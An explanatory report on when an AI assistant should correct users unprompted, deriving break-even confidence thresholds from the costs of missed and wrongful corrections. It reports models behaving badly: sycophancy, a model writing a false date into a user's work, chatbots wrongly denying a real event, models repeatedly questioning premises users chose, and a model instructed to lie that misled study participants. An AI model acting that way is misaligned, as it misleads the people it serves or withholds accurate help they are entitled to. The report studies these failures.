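# When an AI assistant should correct a user without being asked: error costs and confidence thresholds

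## What an unprompted correction is and the two ways it can go wrong

An AI assistant makes an unprompted correction when it tells a user that something they stated or assumed is false, although they did not ask whether it was true. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a request that contains a false assumption. A user writing a literature review asks for a description of the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". The user wants LaTeX (a typesetting format), formal academic prose and nothing beyond what the request outlines. Tesla showed a Model S prototype in 2009 and launched the car in 2012, but the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a polished paragraph about a 2008 debut.

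When Chen and colleagues sent the request without the literature review and the formatting instructions, the same model gave the right dates and added that Tesla's 2008 car was the Roadster. That reply is an unprompted correction, because the user had asked about features, not the date. The longer prompt discouraged extra remarks, and across their tests Chen and colleagues found that instructions of this kind suppressed corrections the most. But a user who writes "stick to the outline" without knowing that the outline contains a mistake probably isn't asking the assistant to stay silent about it.

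The date in the Tesla request is a false presupposition: a false claim that a question or request takes for granted without stating it as a claim. Requests can lean on a claim more or less heavily. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, use a five-step scale that an earlier team devised for health questions. Applied to the Tesla date, it would run roughly like this:

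- neutral: did the Model S launch in 2008?
- mild: I have a feeling the Model S launched in 2008, did it?
- unequivocal: what evidence shows that the Model S launched in 2008?
- writing request: write an article about how the Model S launched in 2008.
- writing demand: write that article, and cite authoritative sources for the date.

An assistant that answers "no" to the neutral question is telling the user what they asked to know. A user who demands an article with citations isn't asking whether the claim is true, so an assistant that objects is correcting them unprompted. The mild version is a borderline case, and it matters little how one classifies it.

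Refusing a task is different from correcting the user. An assistant can decline to write the paragraph without saying what is wrong with it, or write the whole paragraph and add a line about the date. Chen and colleagues scored outright refusals as strong corrections and silent repairs, where the model leaves out the false claim or replaces it with the true one without comment, as weak corrections. That scoring makes sense for measuring whether the output is accurate, but it doesn't fit the definition here, which requires telling the user. If the assistant changes 2008 to 2012 without comment, the paragraph is better, but the user may still say 2008 at the next group meeting.

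Arguing for a value is different from correcting an error, because a person with an unusual preference has made no factual mistake. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, and it scores the two behaviours separately. In the correction test, a simulated user sends a dense paragraph that contains one false claim and makes no request. In the steering test, the simulated user has an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, and faces a choice in which following it means giving up something conventional, such as money. The assistant scores well if it helps with the preference and badly if it persuades the user to choose the money. Anthropic's models did best across the benchmark's six behaviours overall but worst on the steering test.

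### Four outcomes, two of them errors

The user's belief is either true or false, and the assistant either speaks or does not.

| | Assistant corrects | Assistant stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **User's belief is false** | Right correction | Missed correction |
| **User's belief is true** | Wrongful correction | Right silence |

The literature review ended in a missed correction, meaning that the assistant stayed silent about a false belief. Such silence may strengthen the belief. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) reports experiments with people who held mistaken ideas about money, in which talking with a chatbot that had no instruction to correct them could entrench the misconception.

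A wrongful correction is an unprompted correction of a true belief. ChatGPT made one in January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The technology magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had captured him, in a question that Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, rejected "the premise of your question" and suggested that the user had probably come across misinformation. Both systems could search the web. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched and answered correctly. They concluded that the errors came from inconsistent decisions about when to search, not just from old training data.

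Researchers have paid much more attention to missed corrections than to unwarranted ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, point out that most tests focus on questions with false presuppositions and often ignore how a method treats ordinary questions. An assistant that objected to everything would do very well on such a test. Wang and colleagues therefore also count objections to true presuppositions as errors.

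The table omits two complications. Every correction, even a right one, interrupts the user, lengthens the reply, and may irritate. The assistant can also choose a response between correcting and staying silent, such as hedging, asking where the user got the date, or suggesting that the user check it. In this report, "doubt flag" means any of these responses.

The base rate is the share of user statements or questions that contain a false belief. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real chatbot questions by hand and found a false presupposition in about 13% of them. Precision is the share of corrections that are right, and it depends on the base rate. If an assistant objected to all 13 of the flawed questions in such a sample and also to 13 of the 87 sound ones, it would miss no false presuppositions, but half of its corrections would be wrong.

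An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. An instruction to speak up when 80% sure is not much use to an assistant that is right only half the time at that confidence. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the best-known case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o whose sycophancy OpenAI traced partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sycophancy leads to missed corrections, but it isn't the only cause. Chen and colleagues argue that in cases like the Tesla request, the pressure comes from the task and not from a wish to side with the user's opinion.

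All the examples so far concern facts that anyone can look up. A contested claim is one that informed people disagree about, whether they are experts, members of the public or both. Such claims are harder to call true or false.

### Fiction, hypotheticals and other people's views

"Stated or assumed" has to mean put forward as true of the actual world. A novelist who asks for help with a chase scene in which the hero escapes in a Model S in 2008 has not claimed that anyone could buy one that year. The same goes for a joke that depends on the wrong date. If the assistant objects anyway, it tells someone they are mistaken about a date they may have right, and that counts as a wrongful correction even though the sentence on the page was false. So what matters is how likely it is that the *user* is wrong, which can be much lower than the chance that the words are. (A novelist who says the book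 must be historically accurate is back to making claims about the world, and would presumably want to hear about the car.)

Hypotheticals work the same way. A user who writes "suppose the Model S had launched in 2008, would the financial crisis have sunk it?" has chosen the premise deliberately. Larson complains in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models* that models keep questioning premises like this. In Larson's medical example, the user wants to know what follows from a diagnosis, and the model keeps asking whether there was one. This is a commentator's observation and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, though the pattern is easy to recognise.

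When a user reports someone else's view, whether they are committed to it depends on what they do with it. "My brother insists the Model S came out in 2008, help me write back to him" doesn't commit the user to any claim about the car. But a user who writes "My supervisor says it came out in 2008, so put that in the timeline" is relying on the date, and attributing it to the supervisor changes little.

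Some errors make no difference to the task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cut a passage about the Model S's battery by half, and the passage gives the wrong launch date in a clause that won't survive the cut. Pointing out the error would still be an unprompted correction, but it would be worth very little, perhaps too little to justify the interruption that any correction causes. The definition should include such cases, because whether a correction is worth making is the question we are trying to answer.

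### What a user wants who says "I believe that..."

In November 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a study of the hardest case, in which Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested how 24 language models handle statements of belief. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, the team started with 1,000 sentences in ten subjects. Half were true, and the other half were versions the team had altered to make them false. Thirteen tasks built on these sentences gave 13,000 questions.

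Press accounts contradict each other about the main result. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that every model "systematically failed to correct the false belief" when a user began with "I believe that". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the models corrected the user when they should have acknowledged the belief. On mental health care, Scimex stresses that challenging a patient's false beliefs can be crucial, while Nature Asia stresses that acknowledging them is often important for diagnosis.

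The wording of the test shows that Nature Asia reports the finding correctly and Scimex has it backwards. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), the same project's preprint, which covers 15 models, gives the prompt. The user says "I believe that *p*" and then asks "Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is yes, whatever *p* is, and models lost marks by fact-checking *p* instead. Zou gives a similar example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth.

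Models released from May 2024 on were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely, according to Nature Asia. Dolan reports that GPT-4o's score fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models were better at attributing false beliefs to people other than the user, averaging 95% when the belief was held by a "James" or a "Mary" and 62.6% when it was held by "I". All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

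"I believe that humans use 10% of their brains" makes two claims, one about brains and one about the speaker. Saying that the first is a myth fits the definition of an unprompted correction, and the correction is right. The problem with ChatGPT's reply is that it gave the correction instead of an answer. "Yes, you told me so, though the evidence is against it" would have covered both. But people are rarely mistaken about the second claim. Zou told Dolan that a model may respond with something like "you don't really believe" it, which wrongly corrects a true statement about the user's own mind. Suzgun and colleagues also record a model rejecting a user's true belief that Geoffrey Hinton had won a Nobel Prize.

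A claim that begins with "I believe that" is still open to correction, unlike a claim in a novel or a hypothetical. The phrase usually signals less than full confidence, and a person who is unsure of something may be especially glad to hear that it is wrong.

DeepSeek's models have made both kinds of error. R1 fact-checked people who wanted only an acknowledgement, and the later V3.2 let a wrong date into a literature review. A single instruction to correct more, or to correct less, would fix one of these errors and worsen the other. An assistant therefore has to decide case by case, with only an estimate of how likely the user is to be wrong. Correcting does less expected harm than staying silent when that estimate is above a certain level, called the break-even probability. The assistant needs a way to judge how high that level is and what should change it.

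## How confident the assistant must be: deriving the threshold

To find the break-even probability, compare the harm to expect from speaking with the harm to expect from silence. Take the user whose literature review has Tesla launching the Model S in 2008, and suppose the assistant thinks the date is probably wrong but isn't sure. The comparison needs four quantities:

- q is the probability that the user is wrong.
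- M is the harm of a missed correction.
- W is the harm of a wrongful correction.
- k is the fixed cost of correcting, which the user pays even when the correction is right.

Silence does no harm if the user is right and does harm M if the user is wrong, so its expected harm is qM. A correction costs k in either case and does a further harm W if the user was right, which has probability 1 − q. Its expected harm is (1 − q)W + k. The assistant should therefore correct when

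qM > (1 − q)W + k.

Adding qW to both sides gives q(M + W) > W + k, and dividing by M + W gives

q > (W + k) / (M + W).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If k is small enough to ignore, this probability depends only on how many times worse a wrongful correction is than a missed one.

| Harm of a wrongful correction (k = 0) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| W = M/4 | 0.2 |
| W = M | 0.5 |
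| W = 3M | 0.75 |
| W = 9M | 0.9 |

In the top row, the assistant objects to beliefs that are probably true. Acting on a probable false alarm is common practice where missing a real error would do serious harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The table can also be read from right to left, to find the judgement about costs that a threshold implies. A developer who tells an assistant to speak up only when it is 90% sure is treating a wrongful correction as nine times as bad as a missed one, perhaps without meaning to. Horvitz notes in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that thresholds designers or users set directly imply such a judgement. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests finding a doctor's threshold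 by asking the maximum number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. If the answer is ten, the threshold is 0.1. The matching question for an assistant is how many right corrections it takes to make up for one wrongful one, and an answer of three means a threshold of 0.75.

A threshold of 0.75 is the confidence required for the least certain correction worth making. A calibrated assistant that follows it will also make many corrections at 90% or 99% confidence, so well over 75% of its corrections should be right.

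The fixed cost of reading a correction raises the threshold slightly. Suppose we measure harm in minutes of the user's time. An uncorrected wrong date takes 10 minutes to fix later (M). A wrongful correction takes 30 (W), because the user changes a right date in several places and then has to change it back. Reading any correction takes 1 minute. (These figures are made up for the arithmetic; "What each error costs" covers the evidence on the real sizes.) The break-even probability is then (30 + 1) / (10 + 30) = 0.775, compared with 0.75 when only W and M are counted.

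The threshold rises with k and reaches 1 when k equals M. When k is greater than M, the assistant should say nothing even if it is certain of the mistake, because hearing about it would be worse for the user than the mistake itself. The wrong launch date in a clause that the user is about to cut is an example, because M is close to zero there and k is larger even for a short remark.

An assistant can weigh the same factors without assigning them numbers. SpotMe, the system in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), tracks what a user is focused on and decides whether to offer help, for example when the user misreads a figure on the screen. It bases this decision on the strength of the evidence, the expected benefit, the cost of silence and the cost of intervening. Such a policy is easier to write than one that needs four numbers, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

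### When the user doesn't believe the correction

The derivation so far assumes that the user believes whatever the assistant tells them. Some users won't. Let a be the share of false beliefs that a correction changes and b the share of true beliefs that it changes. A right correction then removes only aM of harm on average, and a wrongful one does only bW. The break-even probability becomes

(bW + k) / (aM + bW).

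If a correction is equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong, a and b are equal, and with k = 0 they cancel out. The confidence the assistant needs then doesn't depend on how persuasive it is. With a fixed cost, a less persuasive assistant needs more confidence, because the user spends the minute reading whether or not they are persuaded. With the figures above, an assistant that changes half of all beliefs it objects to needs a confidence of 0.80. One that changes a tenth of them needs 1.0, so it should not correct users at all.

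Users may also be more likely to resist wrongful corrections than right ones, since someone with a true belief often has a good reason for it. If corrections change half of the false beliefs and a quarter of the true ones, the threshold falls to 0.68. If those shares are swapped, it rises to 0.91. The formula probably understates the harm of wrongful corrections slightly. A user who knows the date is right and ignores the objection may still trust the assistant less afterwards, and that loss of trust is a part of W that doesn't shrink with b.

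Medicine has the same complication, because treatments sometimes fail. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) extend the standard medical threshold to cover it in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*. If an intervention does more harm than good, adjusting the threshold may not help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a test in which a monitor rolled an AI agent back whenever it predicted a failure. The agent succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, and between 43% and 54% of the time at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. Changing the threshold changed how often the monitor intervened, but at every setting the rollbacks caused more failures than they prevented.

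The rule could account for whether the user will believe a correction by predicting whether they will accept it. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for assistants that offer unrequested help. The assistant speaks when the probability that the user will accept exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + p × C_FN), where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of missed help and p the probability that the user needs help. With equal costs, the required chance of acceptance is 50% if the assistant is certain that the user needs help, and 67% if p is 50%.

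Treating a user's acceptance as evidence that the assistant was right to step in seems sensible for offers of help, since a rejected offer is a nuisance and an accepted one is usually welcome. It can be badly misleading for corrections, because a wrong correction harms the user who accepts it.

### Adding the doubt flag

An assistant at 60% doesn't have to choose between "that's wrong" and nothing. It can say that the date looks early and is worth checking. Suppose such a flag removes 60% of false beliefs, dislodges 10% of true ones and costs half a minute to read. Keep M = 10, W = 30 and k = 1, and go back to assuming that users believe outright corrections. The expected harms in minutes are:

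- silence: 10q
- flag: 0.4 × 10q + 0.1 × 30(1 − q) + 0.5, which simplifies to q + 3.5
- correction: 30(1 − q) + 1, which simplifies to 31 − 30q

| Probability that the user is wrong | Silence | Flag | Correction | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 25.0 | silence |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | flag |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 7.0 | flag |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 4.45 | 2.5 | correction |

There are now two thresholds. Flagging is better than silence when 10q > q + 3.5, so when q is above about 0.39. Correcting outright is better than flagging when q + 3.5 > 31 − 30q, so when q is above about 0.89. Without the flag, the assistant would stay silent when q is below 0.78 and correct the user when it is higher.

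So when the assistant can flag a doubt, it should speak up at a much lower confidence than before, but make a flat correction only at a much higher one. At 0.80 confidence, a correction is better than silence, but a flag is better than both. If a developer adds doubt flags without raising the correction threshold, the assistant will make too many flat corrections.

For any other figures, let a and b be the shares of false and true beliefs that the flag changes, and f its cost. The lower threshold is

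(bW + f) / (aM + bW),

and the upper one is

((1 − b)W + k − f) / ((1 − a)M + (1 − b)W).

The flag is useful in this example because it dislodges 60% of false beliefs but only 10% of true ones. It prompts people to check, and most of those who were right find that out. If it also dislodged 60% of true beliefs, it would be little more than a weak correction, and the middle zone would shrink to between 0.77 and 0.78. If it also took a full minute, the zone would vanish. Whether real hedges behave like this flag is an empirical question, discussed in "Who weighs the errors, and whether voicing doubt avoids the choice".

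Horvitz derived a pair of thresholds like this in 1999 for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment when it was high. Asking suits the middle range because it is less of a nuisance than an unwanted appointment but less useful than a wanted one.

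Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted interruption is then more harmful. It is lower for someone in a hurry, who loses more if help doesn't come.

### Where the rule comes from

Doctors had a rule for setting this threshold before programmers did. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the model's assumptions: one illness, a well-defined and effective treatment, and a doctor who must decide while still unsure of the diagnosis. The treatment has a downside for everyone who gets it, ill or healthy, but benefits only the ill.

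*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is equivalent to the rule for corrections. Correcting a user who is wrong prevents a loss of M but causes a loss of k, so B = M − k. Correcting a user who is right does harm H = W + k. Substituting these values into the formula gives (W + k) / (M + W).

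Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds a diagnostic test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and, between the two, test and act on the result.

This resembles the doubt flag, except that a test informs the doctor before the doctor acts, while a flag leaves the checking to the user. An assistant's nearest equivalent to a test is a web search. Suppose a search settles the date for certain and makes the user wait half a minute. With the same figures as before, the assistant should search, rather than stay silent or correct the user outright, whenever the probability that the user is wrong is between about 0.06 and 0.98. A perfect search saves 3 minutes compared with the flag at every probability, so the flag hardly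 matters any more. Real searches sometimes return bad results, which narrows the range. Still, ChatGPT had a search tool available when it told WIRED that the capture of Maduro hadn't happened, and by this arithmetic it should have used it.

If checking is slow or expensive, it makes sense to save it for cases near the threshold. Fu and colleagues had their assistant reason at length only when its first estimate fell within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. The assistant's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of needed interventions it made, rose from 83% to 88%. Reasoning at length about every case gave 87%.

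Pauker and Kassirer's model assumes that a test has two possible results and fixed reliability. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this assumption makes doctors test too little when results actually come in degrees. A similar bias seems likely for flags, because an assistant can word its doubt more or less strongly. Flagging should be worthwhile over a wider range of confidence levels for an assistant that fits its wording to the case than for one that always uses the same phrase.

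Engineers derived the rule differently. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the answer, which is to abstain when the expected cost of classifying is higher than the cost of abstaining. In Chow's model, every abstention has the same cost. An assistant's silence has no cost when the user is right, so the formula needs both M and W, but the rule is still a single cut-off on a probability.

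People who train and test language models now use Chow's idea as a scoring system. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), where t is the confidence the user has asked for. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3, which is the case W = 3M. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reuses a prompt from a 2025 preprint that asks for more than 75% confidence, but corrects the penalty from 2 points to 3. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from about 67% confidence, which is lower than the prompt asked for.

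*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scoring in different units. With a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the decisions.

Elkan's paper, which brought the rule into machine learning in its general form, proves that point along with several others. It starts from a table of costs, with one entry for each combination of decision and truth. For corrections the entries are:

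| | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant corrects | k | W + k |
| Assistant stays silent | M | 0 |

Elkan requires the wrong decision to be worse than the right one in each column. If k is larger than M, the left column breaks this condition, and Elkan also concludes that the assistant should always choose silence. The paper allows the entries to differ from case to case. Approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank needs less suspicion to refuse a large one. An assistant that uses a single threshold for every statement treats a wrong launch date and a wrong drug dose as equally harmful.

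### What the rule assumes

All the harms have to be measured on one scale. Minutes are a workable unit when the possible error is a date in a literature review, but a wrongful correction may also make the user trust their own memory less, and someone has to decide how many minutes that harm equals. Pauker and Kassirer's method has the same requirement. Gouvernet and colleagues consider it an advantage that costs and benefits are in the same units, but they concede that every way of expressing them is open to criticism.

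The harms must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a violation of this rule in a well-known dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer was, so both refusals should have the same entry. The 1 is missed profit, which is measured from a different baseline than the 5.

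The same mistake is easy to make with corrections. If an evaluator subtracts M when an assistant stays silent about an error and also adds M when it points the error out, the evaluator counts the benefit of correcting twice. For W = 3M, this lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6.

Djulbegovic and colleagues describe another form of double counting. The rule works only if the probability and the harms are independent. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the new clot, which is also the event that treatment should prevent, so the harm can be counted in both the probability and the consequences. An assistant would make the same mistake if it estimated the chance that the user is *seriously* wrong and then multiplied that by the harm of an average error. So q must be only the chance that the belief is false.

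*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) therefore calibrates its estimates before applying the rule. Small errors do little damage. Choosing wrongly between correction and silence loses, on average, (M + W) times the distance between q and the threshold, so with M = 10 and W = 30, a case that is 0.05 on the wrong side loses 2 minutes. Large errors can make the rule worse than no rule. When Fu and colleagues ran a model without calibrating it, a plain threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score of 81%, while a threshold calculated from the error costs gave 47%.

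That comparison is a bit unfair, since F1 ignores the costs used to calculate the threshold. But precision also fell, from 72% to 60%, even though the assistant spoke less often. Requiring more confidence should have made it right more often when it spoke, so its probabilities must have been poor at separating good interventions from bad ones. The section "How likely it is that this user is wrong" discusses how an assistant might get a better estimate.

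A model can also state a reasonable probability and then fail to act on it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models decisions of this form. In one, a student has passed none of nine courses, needless support would cost 100 and missing a dropout would cost 1,000, so the break-even probability of dropout is 0.091. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

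Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities, even though the evidence about the student was the same. When Yamin and colleagues left out a cost, so that no threshold existed, the models correctly identified what information they had in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training fixed much of this, and larger models are more coherent. For a small model, though, it is probably safer to ask for the probability separately, without mentioning costs, and compare it with the threshold in ordinary code.

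The rule also treats each decision as the only one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Chow's rule is optimal in a one-step setting, whereas some mistakes are easy to undo later and others aren't. Opening the wrong file is harmless, but emailing the wrong person may not be. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, include the value of waiting in their model of when an assistant should take the initiative. In a long conversation about the literature review, the assistant might stay silent about the date while the user is still brainstorming and bring it up when they ask for a final draft. Early silence is then less harmful than M implies, provided the user comes back.

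Finally, comparing expected harms assumes indifference to risk. The rule treats a 10% chance of losing 30 minutes as being as bad as a certain loss of 3 minutes. Someone who dreads large losses may consider the 10% chance worse. If they count each harm as the square of its size, then with M = 10, W = 30 and k = 0, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 900 / (100 + 900) = 0.9. If M were the larger harm, the same attitude would lower the threshold.

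The medical threshold is based on expected utility theory. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that people often violate this theory, and offer this as one reason why doctors' behaviour differs from what the model recommends. Gouvernet and colleagues add that people accept this kind of calculation more readily for programmes that affect whole populations than for one patient. An assistant faces the same sort of choice repeatedly, so it is easier to defend averaging as a policy for the assistant than to defend it to the one user who loses the half hour.

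## What each error costs

The last section used made-up numbers of minutes. The real threshold depends on M, W and k, each of which has several parts.

| Missed correction (M) | Wrongful correction (W) | Any correction, right or wrong (k) |
|---|---|---|
| The user acts on a false belief | The user acts on a false belief | The user spends time reading it |
| The user repeats it to others | The user repeats it to others | It breaks the user's concentration |
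| The user takes silence as agreement | The user spends time checking, or undoes correct work | The user finds it annoying |
| The user comes to hold the belief more firmly | The user trusts their own knowledge less | The user pays less attention to the next one |
| | The user trusts the assistant less | |

The top two rows are the same for both errors. Someone who thinks the Model S came out in 2008 will write the same wrong sentence whether they already believed that date or got it from the assistant. If nothing else mattered, M and W would be equal and the threshold would be 0.5. Anyone who wants the assistant to be 75% or 90% sure before it corrects a user therefore needs a reason to count wrongful corrections as worse.

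### Causing an error and leaving one in place

One such reason is that the assistant causes the harm of a wrongful correction but only allows the harm of a missed one. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent equal harm, a view philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing. Philippa Foot illustrated it with two versions of a case in which a driver is rushing to save five people. In the first, the driver passes someone who will die without help. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. If the driver goes on, one person dies and five live in both versions, but most people think going on is permissible only in the first.

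If a user had the right date and changed it on the assistant's advice, the assistant caused the error. If harm that the assistant causes counts double, and wrongly correcting a user is otherwise as bad as leaving a mistake uncorrected, the confidence threshold for correcting the user rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

James Rachels attacked the doctrine in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds that his cousin has slipped and is already drowning, so he just watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. Shelly Kagan, another critic of the doctrine, pointed out that this doesn't follow, since a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another.

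Even people who accept the doctrine should probably give it little weight here, because the assistant risks harming the same user it is trying to help, whereas Foot's driver would sacrifice one person to save others. Surgeons routinely take the assistant's kind of risk, and nobody expects them to be certain. If users make fewer mistakes overall with an assistant that speaks up at 60% confidence, they seem to have little reason to mind that it caused some of the remaining ones.

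The assistant also often does more than leave an error uncorrected. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the 2008 launch into the literature review in its own words, so it contributed to the error. The distinction between contributing to an error and leaving one uncorrected fits better when the false belief never enters the assistant's work, such as when a user mentions the wrong date while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

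### Correcting someone who didn't ask

Surgeons have their patients' consent. Similarly, a user who asks "is this date right?" accepts some risk of a wrong answer, but a user who asks for a paragraph about batteries hasn't. This seems like a real difference, and it gives some support to a higher confidence threshold for unrequested corrections.

People can't ask about mistakes they don't know they are making. A driver with a flat tyre would want a passer-by to mention it, even without having asked anyone to inspect the car. The decision to correct a user should depend on whether they would want to know they were wrong, and most people who rely on a date in their own work presumably would.

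Right corrections can annoy people too, so most of the annoyance of an uninvited remark belongs in k. Some evidence suggests that this annoyance is small. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a language model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. On a scale from -2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), participants in the first study rated the model that argued against the theory at 0.41 and the one that argued for it at 0.83. They liked contradiction less but still found it more collaborative than adversarial, and their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation. Across all four studies, among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants gave higher overall ratings to the model that argued against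 the theory.

These participants had signed up to discuss the belief, though. Someone who is trying to finish a literature review may be less patient.

### Losing a true belief to a trusted source

A wrongful correction does most of its harm when the user accepts it, and people accept surprisingly many. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

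In one experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The model talked 42% of people out of the right answer. When it could only name the wrong answer, without giving reasons, it still changed 17% of answers.

The user may also be more confident in the new falsehood than they would have been in an old one. In another of these experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a last question that participants were unsure about. The discussion raised average confidence from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. A person who is unsure of a date may look it up, but is less likely to after hearing a fluent explanation.

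One reply is that accurate corrections also raise confidence, so the same effect makes omitting one more harmful. Another is that users can recover from being misled. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had deceived them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points on a 100-point scale, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the rebuttal came immediately, and the researchers knew which claims were false. A user who accepts a wrongful correction usually has nobody to rebut it.

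### False alarms and later warnings

A person who hears too many false alarms may stop listening. The best-known example is medical software that warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

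The usual explanation is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians who see enough false alarms start overriding alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could have prevented harm. If assistants affect users the same way, each wrong correction makes later correct ones less useful.

A high override rate doesn't prove this, because doctors may be right to override. *Appropriateness of overridden alerts*, a review of 23 studies, reports that the average share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate ones ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to be much use. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

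Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, question whether researchers have been measuring fatigue. Only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined defined it in a measurable way. They argue that if doctors were fatigued, they would override all types of alert at similar rates, but in one study the rates varied a lot by type. Doctors in that study may have underestimated certain dangers instead. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

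Fatigue may also have causes other than false alarms. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish overload, caused by too much work and too many uninformative alerts, from desensitisation, caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If that drop compounds, doctors are about a quarter as likely to accept the fifth alert as the first. An assistant that points out five real but trivial slips could presumably tire a user in the same way, so part of this cost belongs in k.

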